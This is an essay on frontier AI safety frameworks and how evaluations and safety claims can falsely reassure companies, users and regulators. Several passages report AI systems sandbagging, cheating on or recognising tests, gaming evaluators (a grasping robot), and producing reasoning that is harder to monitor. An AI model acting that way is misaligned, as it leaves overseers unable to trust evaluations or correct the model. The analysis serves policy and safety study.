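A rule against releasing a model without certain safeguards and a promise to release it once they are in place don't imply each other. A hospital that bars surgeons from operating with unwashed hands has not promised to operate on everyone once the surgeons have washed. But people can come to treat a restriction as permission even if its wording never changes. If a framework lists one obstacle to releasing a model and engineers remove it, anyone who still wants to wait has to make a case that isn't in the framework.

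How much this matters depends on what the company would otherwise have done. Suppose the safeguard in the earlier example, which cuts a model's risk from 10 units a month to 1, is ready after eight months. A careless company would have released the unguarded model after six months, adding 60 units by the end of the year. If a commitment makes it wait for the safeguard, it adds only 4 units.

A more careful company has doubts that the safeguard does not address, so without the commitment it would have waited all year and added nothing. If it treats the safeguard as sufficient, it releases the model after eight months and also adds 4 units. The same commitment therefore removes 56 units at the careless company and adds 4 at the careful one. With a safeguard that only halves the risk, these figures become 40 and 20. If-then commitments are therefore most valuable when companies would otherwise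 be careless and the required safeguards are strong.

### What the frameworks promise

Anthropic's policy used to contain both a restriction and a licence. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens with a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards keep the risk acceptable, and it also sets out conditions under which "we may deploy" a model.

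The current version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026 and is mostly neither. For each threshold, a table lists what every developer should do and what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. The recommendations for every developer are restrictions, and usually include making "a strong argument" that the danger is contained, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

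For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, and expects to meet the industry standard too. For more advanced dangers, it mainly promises security projects, monitoring and published reports. A company can carry out such a plan in full and still release a model that falls short of the standard the company itself recommends.

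OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is closer to a plain restriction. A model with "High" capability in one of three areas, such as biology and chemistry, needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. A model with "Critical" capability needs them during development as well. In May 2026, when it published a second framework to meet new laws, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the April 2025 framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

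Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk" and would now consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate safeguards. The change is smaller than it sounds because OpenAI already scored a model's risk after safeguards under the older framework, so a highly capable model could qualify for release if its safeguards lowered the score enough. The new wording makes it clearer that good enough safeguards lead to release.

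Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, starts from capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks. On its website, Google DeepMind promises plans "to ensure severe risks are mitigated when such capability levels are attained." This commits the company to adding safeguards but does not by itself settle whether a release must wait for them. The February 2025 version explicitly allowed general release only after an internal governance body had judged the safety case adequate. That condition restricts release, but a company can easily treat the body's approval as permission to deploy.

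### Pauses and competitors

In its original policy, Anthropic promised to stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research group. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It argued that if one company paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

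The rewritten policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which are those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risk is contained, and it must match their precautions before continuing.

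These are the situations in which Anthropic loses least by stopping, because either it is far enough ahead or its rivals are also being careful. It has not promised to delay if it is in a close race with a careless rival. It writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that leaves it free to decide against pausing.

OpenAI also has a competitor clause. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

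If every company followed that last condition, two rivals could not push each other into ever greater risk, because each would have to stay safer than the other. But one company with no limits could still lead all the others to loosen theirs. A competitor clause therefore replaces a fixed risk tolerance with one that depends partly on the least careful company in the field.

It can also be hard to tell whether the clause applies. Anthropic expects that it will often not know what its competitors are doing and will have to use its best judgement. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to judge its rivals harshly.

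### Who decides what is sufficient

All three companies judge their own safeguards. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. At OpenAI, the company's leaders decide, with advice from an internal safety group. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review, describes the latest version as an improvement that still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

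Outsiders have gained some influence at Anthropic. Since April 2026, the trust has had the power to request an external review of the company's risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers. METR reviewed part of the February 2026 report using evidence Anthropic had not made public. Reviewers can publish their disagreement, which makes a weak argument more embarrassing, but they cannot block a release.

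### The ASL-3 safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic first used its stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. The company could no longer rule out that the model could give dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it had not established this. It therefore added classifiers to block such help and tightened security around the model.

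The commitment in Anthropic's policy barred it from releasing Opus 4 with only its old safeguards, but it also worked as permission to deploy, because Anthropic saw no further reason to wait once the new ones were ready. Whether this made the world safer depends on what Anthropic would have done without the policy. It would probably have released the model around the same time with weaker protections, because it had not confirmed the danger and competitors were selling similar models. If so, most of the safeguards' benefit was a net gain in safety.

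Anthropic also changed the requirements shortly before it had to meet them. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level by the time it built models at the level below. On 14 May, eight days before the release, it decided that ASL-3 security did not need to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. It reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, while only a few employees could steal the model. That argument is sensible, but when a company benefits from changing its own rules, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it did so for good reasons or for convenience.

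### The November 2026 threshold

Another threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, plausibly due in large part to automation. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. The pace has doubled when one year brings the 81-fold gain that would normally take two.

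Anthropic has found this threshold hard to define and revised it in April and July 2026. The July version clarified that AI tools could make progress much faster than it would otherwise be without crossing the threshold, as long as overall progress was steady or slowing. The company wanted the threshold to capture runaway acceleration, which it saw no strong reason to expect in that case.

In August, Anthropic reported that it had not reached the threshold. According to the investor site Webull, it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests had stopped registering improvements. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes METR's review of that report. METR calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied progress 1.97 times as fast as the baseline, and thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the researchers involved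 at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have crossed the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to act on an expected acceleration. This is a strength of the rule because, as Zinner points out, by the time test results show faster progress, the research behind it has already happened. But outsiders cannot check the forecast, because Anthropic did not publish enough of the evidence behind it.

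The policy attaches several consequences to the threshold, but stopping is not automatically one of them:

| Consequence | When it applies | Did the November statement trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment assessments and stronger internal testing | When Anthropic meets the threshold | Yes |
| Outside review of a risk report | When the report covers a model that crosses the threshold and omits important information | Not clearly, since Anthropic named no such model |
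| Delay until the risk is contained | When Anthropic also has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Probably not |
| Protection against misuse or theft even by groups that leading states support | When every developer follows the industry recommendations | No |

The forecasting company FutureSearch likewise treated the filing as a strong sign that a formal finding about a particular model would follow, not as the finding itself. The delay clause probably did not apply, because Anthropic already expected rivals to match its Mythos-class models within a year.

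Anthropic did slow down, however. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and would wait longer if its safety and security work was not ready. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the company will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

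Amodei called the training delay proactive, and the policy's plans for the threshold did not require it. Meeting the threshold may have made Anthropic more cautious than its rules required, or the company might have slowed down anyway, since Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September. Either way, Anthropic did not treat its unfinished safeguards as permission to continue at full speed. But the 14-day wait is only about a sixth to a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei had recommended for the industry.

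### Are these commitments worth having?

The best argument for if-then commitments is that they make companies pay for safeguards before they need them. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding weaknesses in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for finding them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October, almost three months ahead of schedule and a month before it announced that it had met the research threshold. The policy calls for this kind of work at that threshold. Anthropic judged its own success and might have done the work anyway, but a published deadline gives staff a strong argument when they ask for money and people.

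Commitments also require a company to make a decision it might otherwise avoid. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the Critical level for hacking. Without a threshold, OpenAI would have had less reason to make that judgement or to tell anyone about it. Any resulting pause may be short, though. OpenAI has since released a model called GPT-6.2 Astra to the public.

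Critics object that developers set their own thresholds and can move them. The record supports this, although not every change weakens the rules. In early November, Anthropic was considering a revision to keep humans in charge of developing its most advanced models, according to *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Defenders can also reply that the science is too young for permanent rules, and that a company stuck with a bad threshold would waste effort on the wrong danger. That is a good reason to allow revisions, but not to let a company make them just before a release without outside approval.

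None of the three companies has built its framework around a numerical limit on acceptable risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI's sections on safeguards as a weak commitment because they don't set a level of assurance. The counterargument is that nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe well enough to enforce a number, and that a number can itself mislead, as the benchmarks behind AAA ratings did. But vague wording lets a company judge its safeguards "sufficient" this year and accept weaker ones for a more dangerous model next year without visibly breaking its promise.

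A list of dangers can also draw attention away from those that aren't on it. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion and manipulation from the risks it tests for under its main framework, and chose to handle them through its terms of service and by monitoring use. Harmful manipulation reappeared as a category in OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements. Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks, yet hacking was the main reason the company held back Mythos Preview. Its staff noticed a danger that wasn't on the list, but the public would have had no promise to hold them to if they had decided differently.

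The risk of false reassurance may be greatest for people outside the companies. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that the February rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. If someone took a job at Anthropic, or a legislator put off a law, because the company had promised to pause, they were relying on a promise it could withdraw. Anthropic's defenders correctly point out that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. But a promise can reassure many people who never read its exceptions.

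Companies' commitments have also helped to produce rules that the companies cannot withdraw. GovAI credits the frameworks with providing a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. The voluntary promises did some lasting good, even where companies later weakened them, if legislators would otherwise have had nothing to build on, but they may have reduced safety overall if the laws would otherwise have been stricter.

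## How evaluations can reassure more than they should

An if-then commitment takes effect only when somebody finds that a model has reached the stated capability, and companies find this out mainly by testing. If the tests miss the capability, a company can keep its commitment as written and still release a dangerous model without the promised safeguards.

A test result affects safety through what people come to believe about the model and how they act on that belief. They may release the model, supervise it less or delay a law. The result can be wrong, but people can also conclude too much from a correct one.

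### What a passed test is worth

Suppose 20 percent of new models are dangerous in some specific way. A test catches 60 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 200 are dangerous, and 80 of those pass. Of the 800 safe models, 760 pass. The probability that a model that passes is dangerous is still 80 / (80 + 760), or about 9.5 percent.

The test was useful, because the probability that the model is dangerous was 20 percent before. But someone who thinks the test catches 95 percent of dangerous models would expect only 10 of them to pass, along with 760 safe ones, and would put the probability at 10 / (10 + 760), or 1.3 percent. That is about seven times too low, even though nobody lied about the result or made an arithmetic mistake.

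A pass also means less when more models are dangerous to begin with. This table gives the chance that a model is dangerous after it passes, if the test still wrongly flags 5 percent of safe models:

| Share of all models that are dangerous | Test catches 30% | Test catches 60% | Test catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.7% | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 15.6% | 9.5% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 42.4% | 29.6% | 5.0% |

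As models become more capable, a larger share of them will probably have dangerous abilities. A developer that keeps running the same test and accepting the same result then takes on more risk each year.

These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. To measure how many dangerous models a test misses, testers would need a collection of models they already knew, from independent evidence, to be dangerous. Readers therefore often have to judge a test by the reputation of the people who ran it.

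### How tests miss dangerous abilities

Testers can underestimate what a model can do if they give it too few attempts, poor instructions or none of the software a real attacker would use. If a model can carry out a particular hack on 1 attempt in 50, testers who try 20 times have a 67 percent chance of seeing it fail every time. An attacker who tries 500 times is almost certain to succeed, and can easily tell which attempt worked.

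A model could also do badly on purpose. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), this helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming, and exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist also made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading, though this depended on the answers being accurate. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

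Some tests have become so easy that models get nearly every task right. Their scores then can't show how much more they could do, and a run of similar top scores can look as if progress has stopped. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low" even after its best tests had become this easy. Evaluators have been open about how hard measurement has become. METR had trouble measuring one model, as The Decoder reported in *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

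A test can also be accurate but cover too little. Guest and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that trains a model not to advise on using viruses as weapons. Someone who sees that the training worked might not realise that the model still gives advice about other pathogens.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic first deployed models with these filters in May 2025 but did not run them on contractors' chats until April 2026. Accurate tests of the filters could have failed to reveal this gap for eleven months, because they measured how well the filters worked, not where Anthropic had switched them on. We can't tell from the number of chats how many were dangerous, and there may have been very few. But the gap led Anthropic to raise its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

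### How caveats get lost

A true summary can also mislead readers. Anthropic disclosed the filter gap in its August 2026 risk report, which also covered how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making this research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." A factor of two was the threshold in the company's safety framework.

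METR also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." On the day the report came out, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) gave readers only the firmer claim, that Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast.

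METR had calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In November, it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Suppose the true figure was normally distributed around 1.97, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The chance that it exceeded two would then be about 44 percent. Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high, which would make the chance smaller, but still much too large to leave out.

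The omission probably did little direct harm. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but objected that the models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. If they had, Anthropic announced it almost four months late, and the extra precautions in its policy could have started sooner.

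METR (2026) had found a related problem with the previous risk report, from February. METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating AI research, but judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of staff, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that such surveys rarely get well-calibrated answers. It adds that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it. A weak argument with a correct conclusion can be more dangerous than one that fails at once, because people may go on trusting it after a later model makes the conclusion false.

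Summaries can also make a finding more alarming. Most of the METR team thought that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. An index of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, and other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. The one-sentence description of the Scripps News report *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gives the speed-up as "around twice as quickly" and omits both the range and the limit to well-specified tasks.

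### What an outside review adds

"Independently reviewed" can describe very different amounts of checking, though readers might expect an outside evaluator to correct a company's errors. For its assessment of acceleration, METR had eleven weeks of access to internal data and interviewed Anthropic's researchers, but it did not ask to try the unreleased models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight.

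As with two safety filters, a second check helps only if it can catch what the first one missed. In the earlier example, a model that passes the first test has a 9.5 percent chance of being dangerous. If it also passes a second, independent test of the same quality, the chance falls to 4.2 percent. If the second evaluator relies entirely on the first one's results, it may miss exactly the same models, which would leave the chance at 9.5 percent.

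Companies can also control what reviewers publish. Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. However, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about acceleration. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster, which is a sensible worry since that might have sped up the whole industry. Because of the redactions, outsiders have to trust METR's judgement much more than METR considered ideal.

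### Success on today's models

False reassurance can also spread from one model to AI in general. Guest and colleagues trace it to systems that only appear to be aligned, methods that work only on current systems, and misleading publicity. They call a system aligned if it acts as its developer intended. They worry about its effect on anyone who influences the release of AI systems, including company leaders and regulators.

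Their example of apparent alignment is a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. It put its hand between the camera and the object instead, so the people judging it thought it had succeeded. Developers can make the same kind of mistake about misuse. Guest and colleagues suggest that Microsoft may have done so in 2016 with Tay, a chatbot that online trolls quickly got to post abusive messages.

A method can also work well on today's models and fail on stronger ones. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, drew wide attention in 2023 for its bad behavior. Guest and colleagues think Microsoft could have improved that behavior with existing training methods, but that the world may be better off because it didn't. The methods might not have worked on more capable systems, and a well-behaved Bing could have persuaded people that the general problem was under control. Instead, the episode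 raised awareness of the problem without doing much harm.

This argument is hard to test, because nobody knows how people would have reacted to a better Bing. It also works only when the visible failure is mild, because a company that left a fault in a model capable of serious cyberattacks would take a far larger risk to teach the same lesson. A safer way to avoid the misunderstanding is to say plainly whether a method will still work on stronger models, as Guest and colleagues also recommend.

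Publicity about safety work can mislead people when a developer does the work mainly to look good, a practice known as safety-washing. Outsiders find this hard to spot, partly because the same training often makes a model both safer and more useful.

Recent evidence supports the concern that evaluation methods can stop working. METR's check on GPT-5 relied partly on the model's written reasoning. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Finding nothing suspicious in a newer model's written reasoning is therefore weaker evidence than it was for GPT-5.

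One response is to monitor the activity inside a model. Anthropic already runs monitors based partly on such methods, but Lindsey's team says the methods are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Someone who heard only that Anthropic can monitor what happens inside its models might well assume that the methods are reliable enough for that role.

### When evaluations make people more careful

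Evaluations can also make people more worried. In 2025, several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that the companies released these models with additional safeguards. The companies treated the uncertainty as a reason for more protection. If they had first required proof of danger, which the tests did not provide, the same results could have reassured them.

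METR's assessment of Anthropic had a similar effect on observers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed its acceleration threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted material. Anthropic had said earlier that week that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and it announced four days after Cotra's article that it had.

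The assessment may also have contributed to Anthropic's decision later that month to delay training its next model, though the order of events doesn't prove it.

The assessment also narrowed a disagreement about whether the rate of progress had changed lastingly. Mowshowitz notes that people who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at its old rate. The results for unreleased models made a lasting change more likely. Still, Brinsa points out that Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later speed-up look larger than it was, and the company's own staff disagreed about how much of it came from AI.

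Risk reports can reveal bad news unrelated to test scores, as Anthropic's did about its filters. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was sceptical of these reports at first, but came to value them because the company was revealing alarming information it did not have to disclose. If a company published only the tests it passed, its reports would be more reassuring but less useful.

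### What decides whether a test helps

Whether a test makes the world safer depends largely on what people would have done without it. In the earlier example with 1,000 models, suppose that a company releases any model it believes is safe enough. It holds back every model that the test flags, because 75 percent of those are dangerous. The number of dangerous models it releases then depends on the highest chance of danger it will accept:

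| Highest chance of danger the company accepts | Dangerous models released with no test | With the test, if the company knows it catches 60% | With the test, if the company thinks it catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| 15% | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 25% | 200 | 80 | 80 |

A company that accepts a 5 percent risk would release nothing if it had no test or if it understood the test correctly. It releases 80 dangerous models only because it overrates the test, so the harm comes entirely from false reassurance. Telling the company how many dangerous models the test misses would prevent this harm.

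At 15 percent, the company releases the same 80 models even though it understands the test perfectly. This is risk compensation, and better information about the test would not change it. The public also gets 760 safe models it would not otherwise have had, so the test may still do more good than harm.

At 25 percent, the company would have released every model. The test keeps 120 dangerous models off the market, and the company releases no more of them if it overrates the test.

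AI companies are probably in this last position with most of their models, because they usually release what they build. Testing those models should therefore reduce risk even if the companies trust the tests too much. Claude Mythos Preview was different, because Anthropic had already decided not to release it to the public. If models become more dangerous and companies hold back more of them, more releases will depend on how much people trust a passing test result.

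Test results may affect governments differently from companies. A government that had no plans to regulate AI loses little when a model passes a test, and an alarming result might prompt it to act. But a government that was about to run its own tests or pass a law could drop those plans after a reassuring result. The same published result could therefore make a company safer while weakening the government's oversight of it.

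## How safety claims affect users and support for regulation

A business that builds an AI model into a product can rarely repeat the developer's tests, so it has to rely partly on the developer's safety claims. Its staff and customers may have only a label, a product name and their own experience to judge the model by. Voters and legislators often know even less about the model, but they decide whether the developer should face stricter rules. Safety claims could therefore lead users to check an AI system less and make the public less likely to support stricter rules for its developer.

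### When it makes sense to check less

Suppose an AI assistant gets 50 of every 1,000 answers wrong. Its users check half of the answers and catch every mistake in the ones they check, so 25 mistakes get through. They might start checking only 10 percent of answers because the assistant has improved, or because someone has told them it is safe:

| Situation | Wrong answers per 1,000 | Share of answers checked | Mistakes that get through |
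|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| Better assistant, same checking | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Better assistant, less checking | 20 | 10% | 18 |
| Original assistant with a reassuring label, less checking | 50 | 10% | 45 |

With the better assistant, users lose about half of the expected safety gain (an offset fraction of 0.53), but fewer mistakes get through than before and users check 400 fewer answers. They may be better off overall. With the label alone, they also check 400 fewer answers, but nearly twice as many mistakes get through.

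Users can learn how reliable an assistant is by checking its answers, though this tells them less about rare dangers. Someone who has checked 100 answers and found no mistakes can be about 95 percent confident that the assistant gets fewer than 3 percent wrong, as long as later questions resemble the earlier ones.

A car with partial driving automation steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over if something goes wrong. If the system makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles on average, someone who drives 1,000 miles a month has a 90 percent chance of seeing no such mistake in the first month, and a 30 percent chance of seeing none in the first year. Drivers who gradually stop watching the road are responding to real evidence that the system usually works, but they are its only backup when it doesn't. A product name that implies the car can drive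 itself could make people stop watching from the first day, before they have any evidence.

The Israeli study of warning systems counted speeding tickets, which don't measure attention, so it can't show whether drivers with those systems also watched the road less.

### What makes people rely on AI

How an AI system presents its answers can affect how much people rely on them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI model called Theta. The researchers wrote Theta's answers in advance to control which were right. People relied more on answers that came with explanations, whether the answers were right or wrong. Citing sources also increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. This is likely because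 a source gives people something to check, while an explanation can make a wrong answer sound well supported.

People who trust an AI more accept more of its mistakes. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that people were most likely to rely too much on AI advice when they rated their trust at 9 or 10, and that those with low trust more often rejected good advice. The correlation between trust and accepting the AI's help was between 0.80 and 0.95, but it was based on averages at each level of trust, which probably exaggerates how well trust predicts an individual's behavior.

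After briefly trying an AI system for reviewing research papers, 22 of 63 people (35 percent) in *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) said they would accept its summaries and reports without further checks. With so few people, the true share could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly half. Nobody in the study completed a full review, so participants might be more careful with work that mattered to them.

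### Safety labels and warnings

A label that vouches for a system may have less effect than its presentation. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance. One group was given an automated adviser with no information about its quality. A second group was told that a reliable agency had certified the automated adviser as unbiased, and a third was told that a mathematical proof showed it would take their investment preferences into account. A fourth group was given a certified human adviser. These differences barely affected trust, but they did affect how well people thought they understood the adviser.

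The researchers then told people whether the investment had succeeded or failed, which substantially changed how much they trusted the adviser. One result is weak evidence of whether an adviser deserves trust, because luck also affects returns. The proof was much better evidence that the adviser would respect their preferences, yet it barely affected their trust.

The experiment used imaginary money. Other research on labels has had mixed results. Tausch and colleagues cite an earlier study in which certification labels for AI had no effect, and another in which seals on shopping websites increased trust. They also cite survey data in which about 71 percent of investors who had used automated advisers called certification very important when choosing a financial adviser. People may value a label when asked about it directly but give it little attention when making a decision.

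In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether warnings make people more careful with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. In all, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with it. Some saw no label, and others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The mildest said only that the chatbot was AI. The second added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third also said that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

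The mildest banner had no detectable effect. The two stronger ones lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 43rd percentile of the unwarned group. They also made people slightly less likely to say they would use it again. But none of the banners clearly made people less sure they had been in the right or more willing to repair the relationship.

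The evidence for that last finding is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The researchers decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would be large enough to matter. With the strongest banner, people's belief that they were in the right fell by 0.09, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.20 to a rise of 0.02, so a useful effect is still possible. The result for willingness to repair the relationship is firmer, because the interval for the strongest banner ruled out an improvement as large as 0.15.

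Ibrahim and colleagues worry that warnings could give a false sense of protection. The experiment did not measure whether people felt protected, and the stronger warnings made them trust the chatbot less. The danger may be greater for legislators, some of whom have proposed warning labels for chatbots. If they require a label and then consider the problem solved, they may put off rules that would change how chatbots behave.

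### Choosing a model by its safety score

A business choosing a model for an AI agent may compare models' scores on a safety benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four such benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They could compare 18 models on three of the benchmarks, which ranked them very differently.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, ranked safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. It came last on one measure from R-Judge, which tests how well models judge records of other agents' actions, recognising only 4 percent of the harmless records as harmless. AgentHarm's main score does not distinguish a model that refuses a harmful task from one that is too weak to finish it. A business that chose a weak model for its high score could lose that protection when it upgraded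 to a stronger one.

R-Judge's own main score has a different problem, which is that a program that calls every record unsafe can outscore models that can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of unsafe records that a model flags and the share of its flags that are correct. About 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, so a program that flagged every record would catch all the unsafe ones and be correct 52.7 percent of the time. It would score 2 × 1 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five such models among the 21 that Wang and colleagues tested.

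Wang and colleagues don't regard the benchmarks as invalid, because each measures different behaviour. The problem arises when a business choosing a model treats one score as a measure of general safety. The study tested only models, so it can't show how often this happens.

### Safety-washing

Safety-washing makes a developer's systems look safer than they are. Limited safety work is not safety-washing if the developer is honest about its limits. For example, a developer might build a filter for questions about biological weapons and say clearly that it does nothing about hacking. Advertising the same filter as proof that the model is safe would be safety-washing, even if the filter worked perfectly.

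Guest and colleagues suggest that developers might do this to avoid regulation or a boycott, and that it makes it harder for society to reward useful safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that requires no intent to deceive. People tend to assume that anything a safety team publishes is about safety, and researchers may describe ordinary improvements as safety work to win grants. Companies may also report safety scores that rise whenever a model becomes more capable.

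Ren and colleagues tested how common such scores were. They combined chat models' results on a dozen ordinary benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, into a single capability score, then measured how closely the models' rankings on safety benchmarks matched their capability rankings. For MT-Bench, which tests whether a model gives the kind of answers people prefer, the correlation was 79 percent. That is close to the 81.5 percent correlation between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams.

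Around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability in this way. A company could therefore improve its score on one of these benchmarks just by training a larger model. That improvement might still be useful, for example if the model gave fewer false answers. But it would not show that the company's safety work had achieved anything, and the larger model could be more dangerous in other ways. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models did worse on tests of sycophancy and of knowledge useful for making weapons.

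The figure of one half applies to the benchmarks and models of 2024. A later, broader study by Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, collected results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks. It found that some safety benchmarks still tracked capability more closely than they tracked other benchmarks for the same safety property. The main results held for models released both before and after October 2024.

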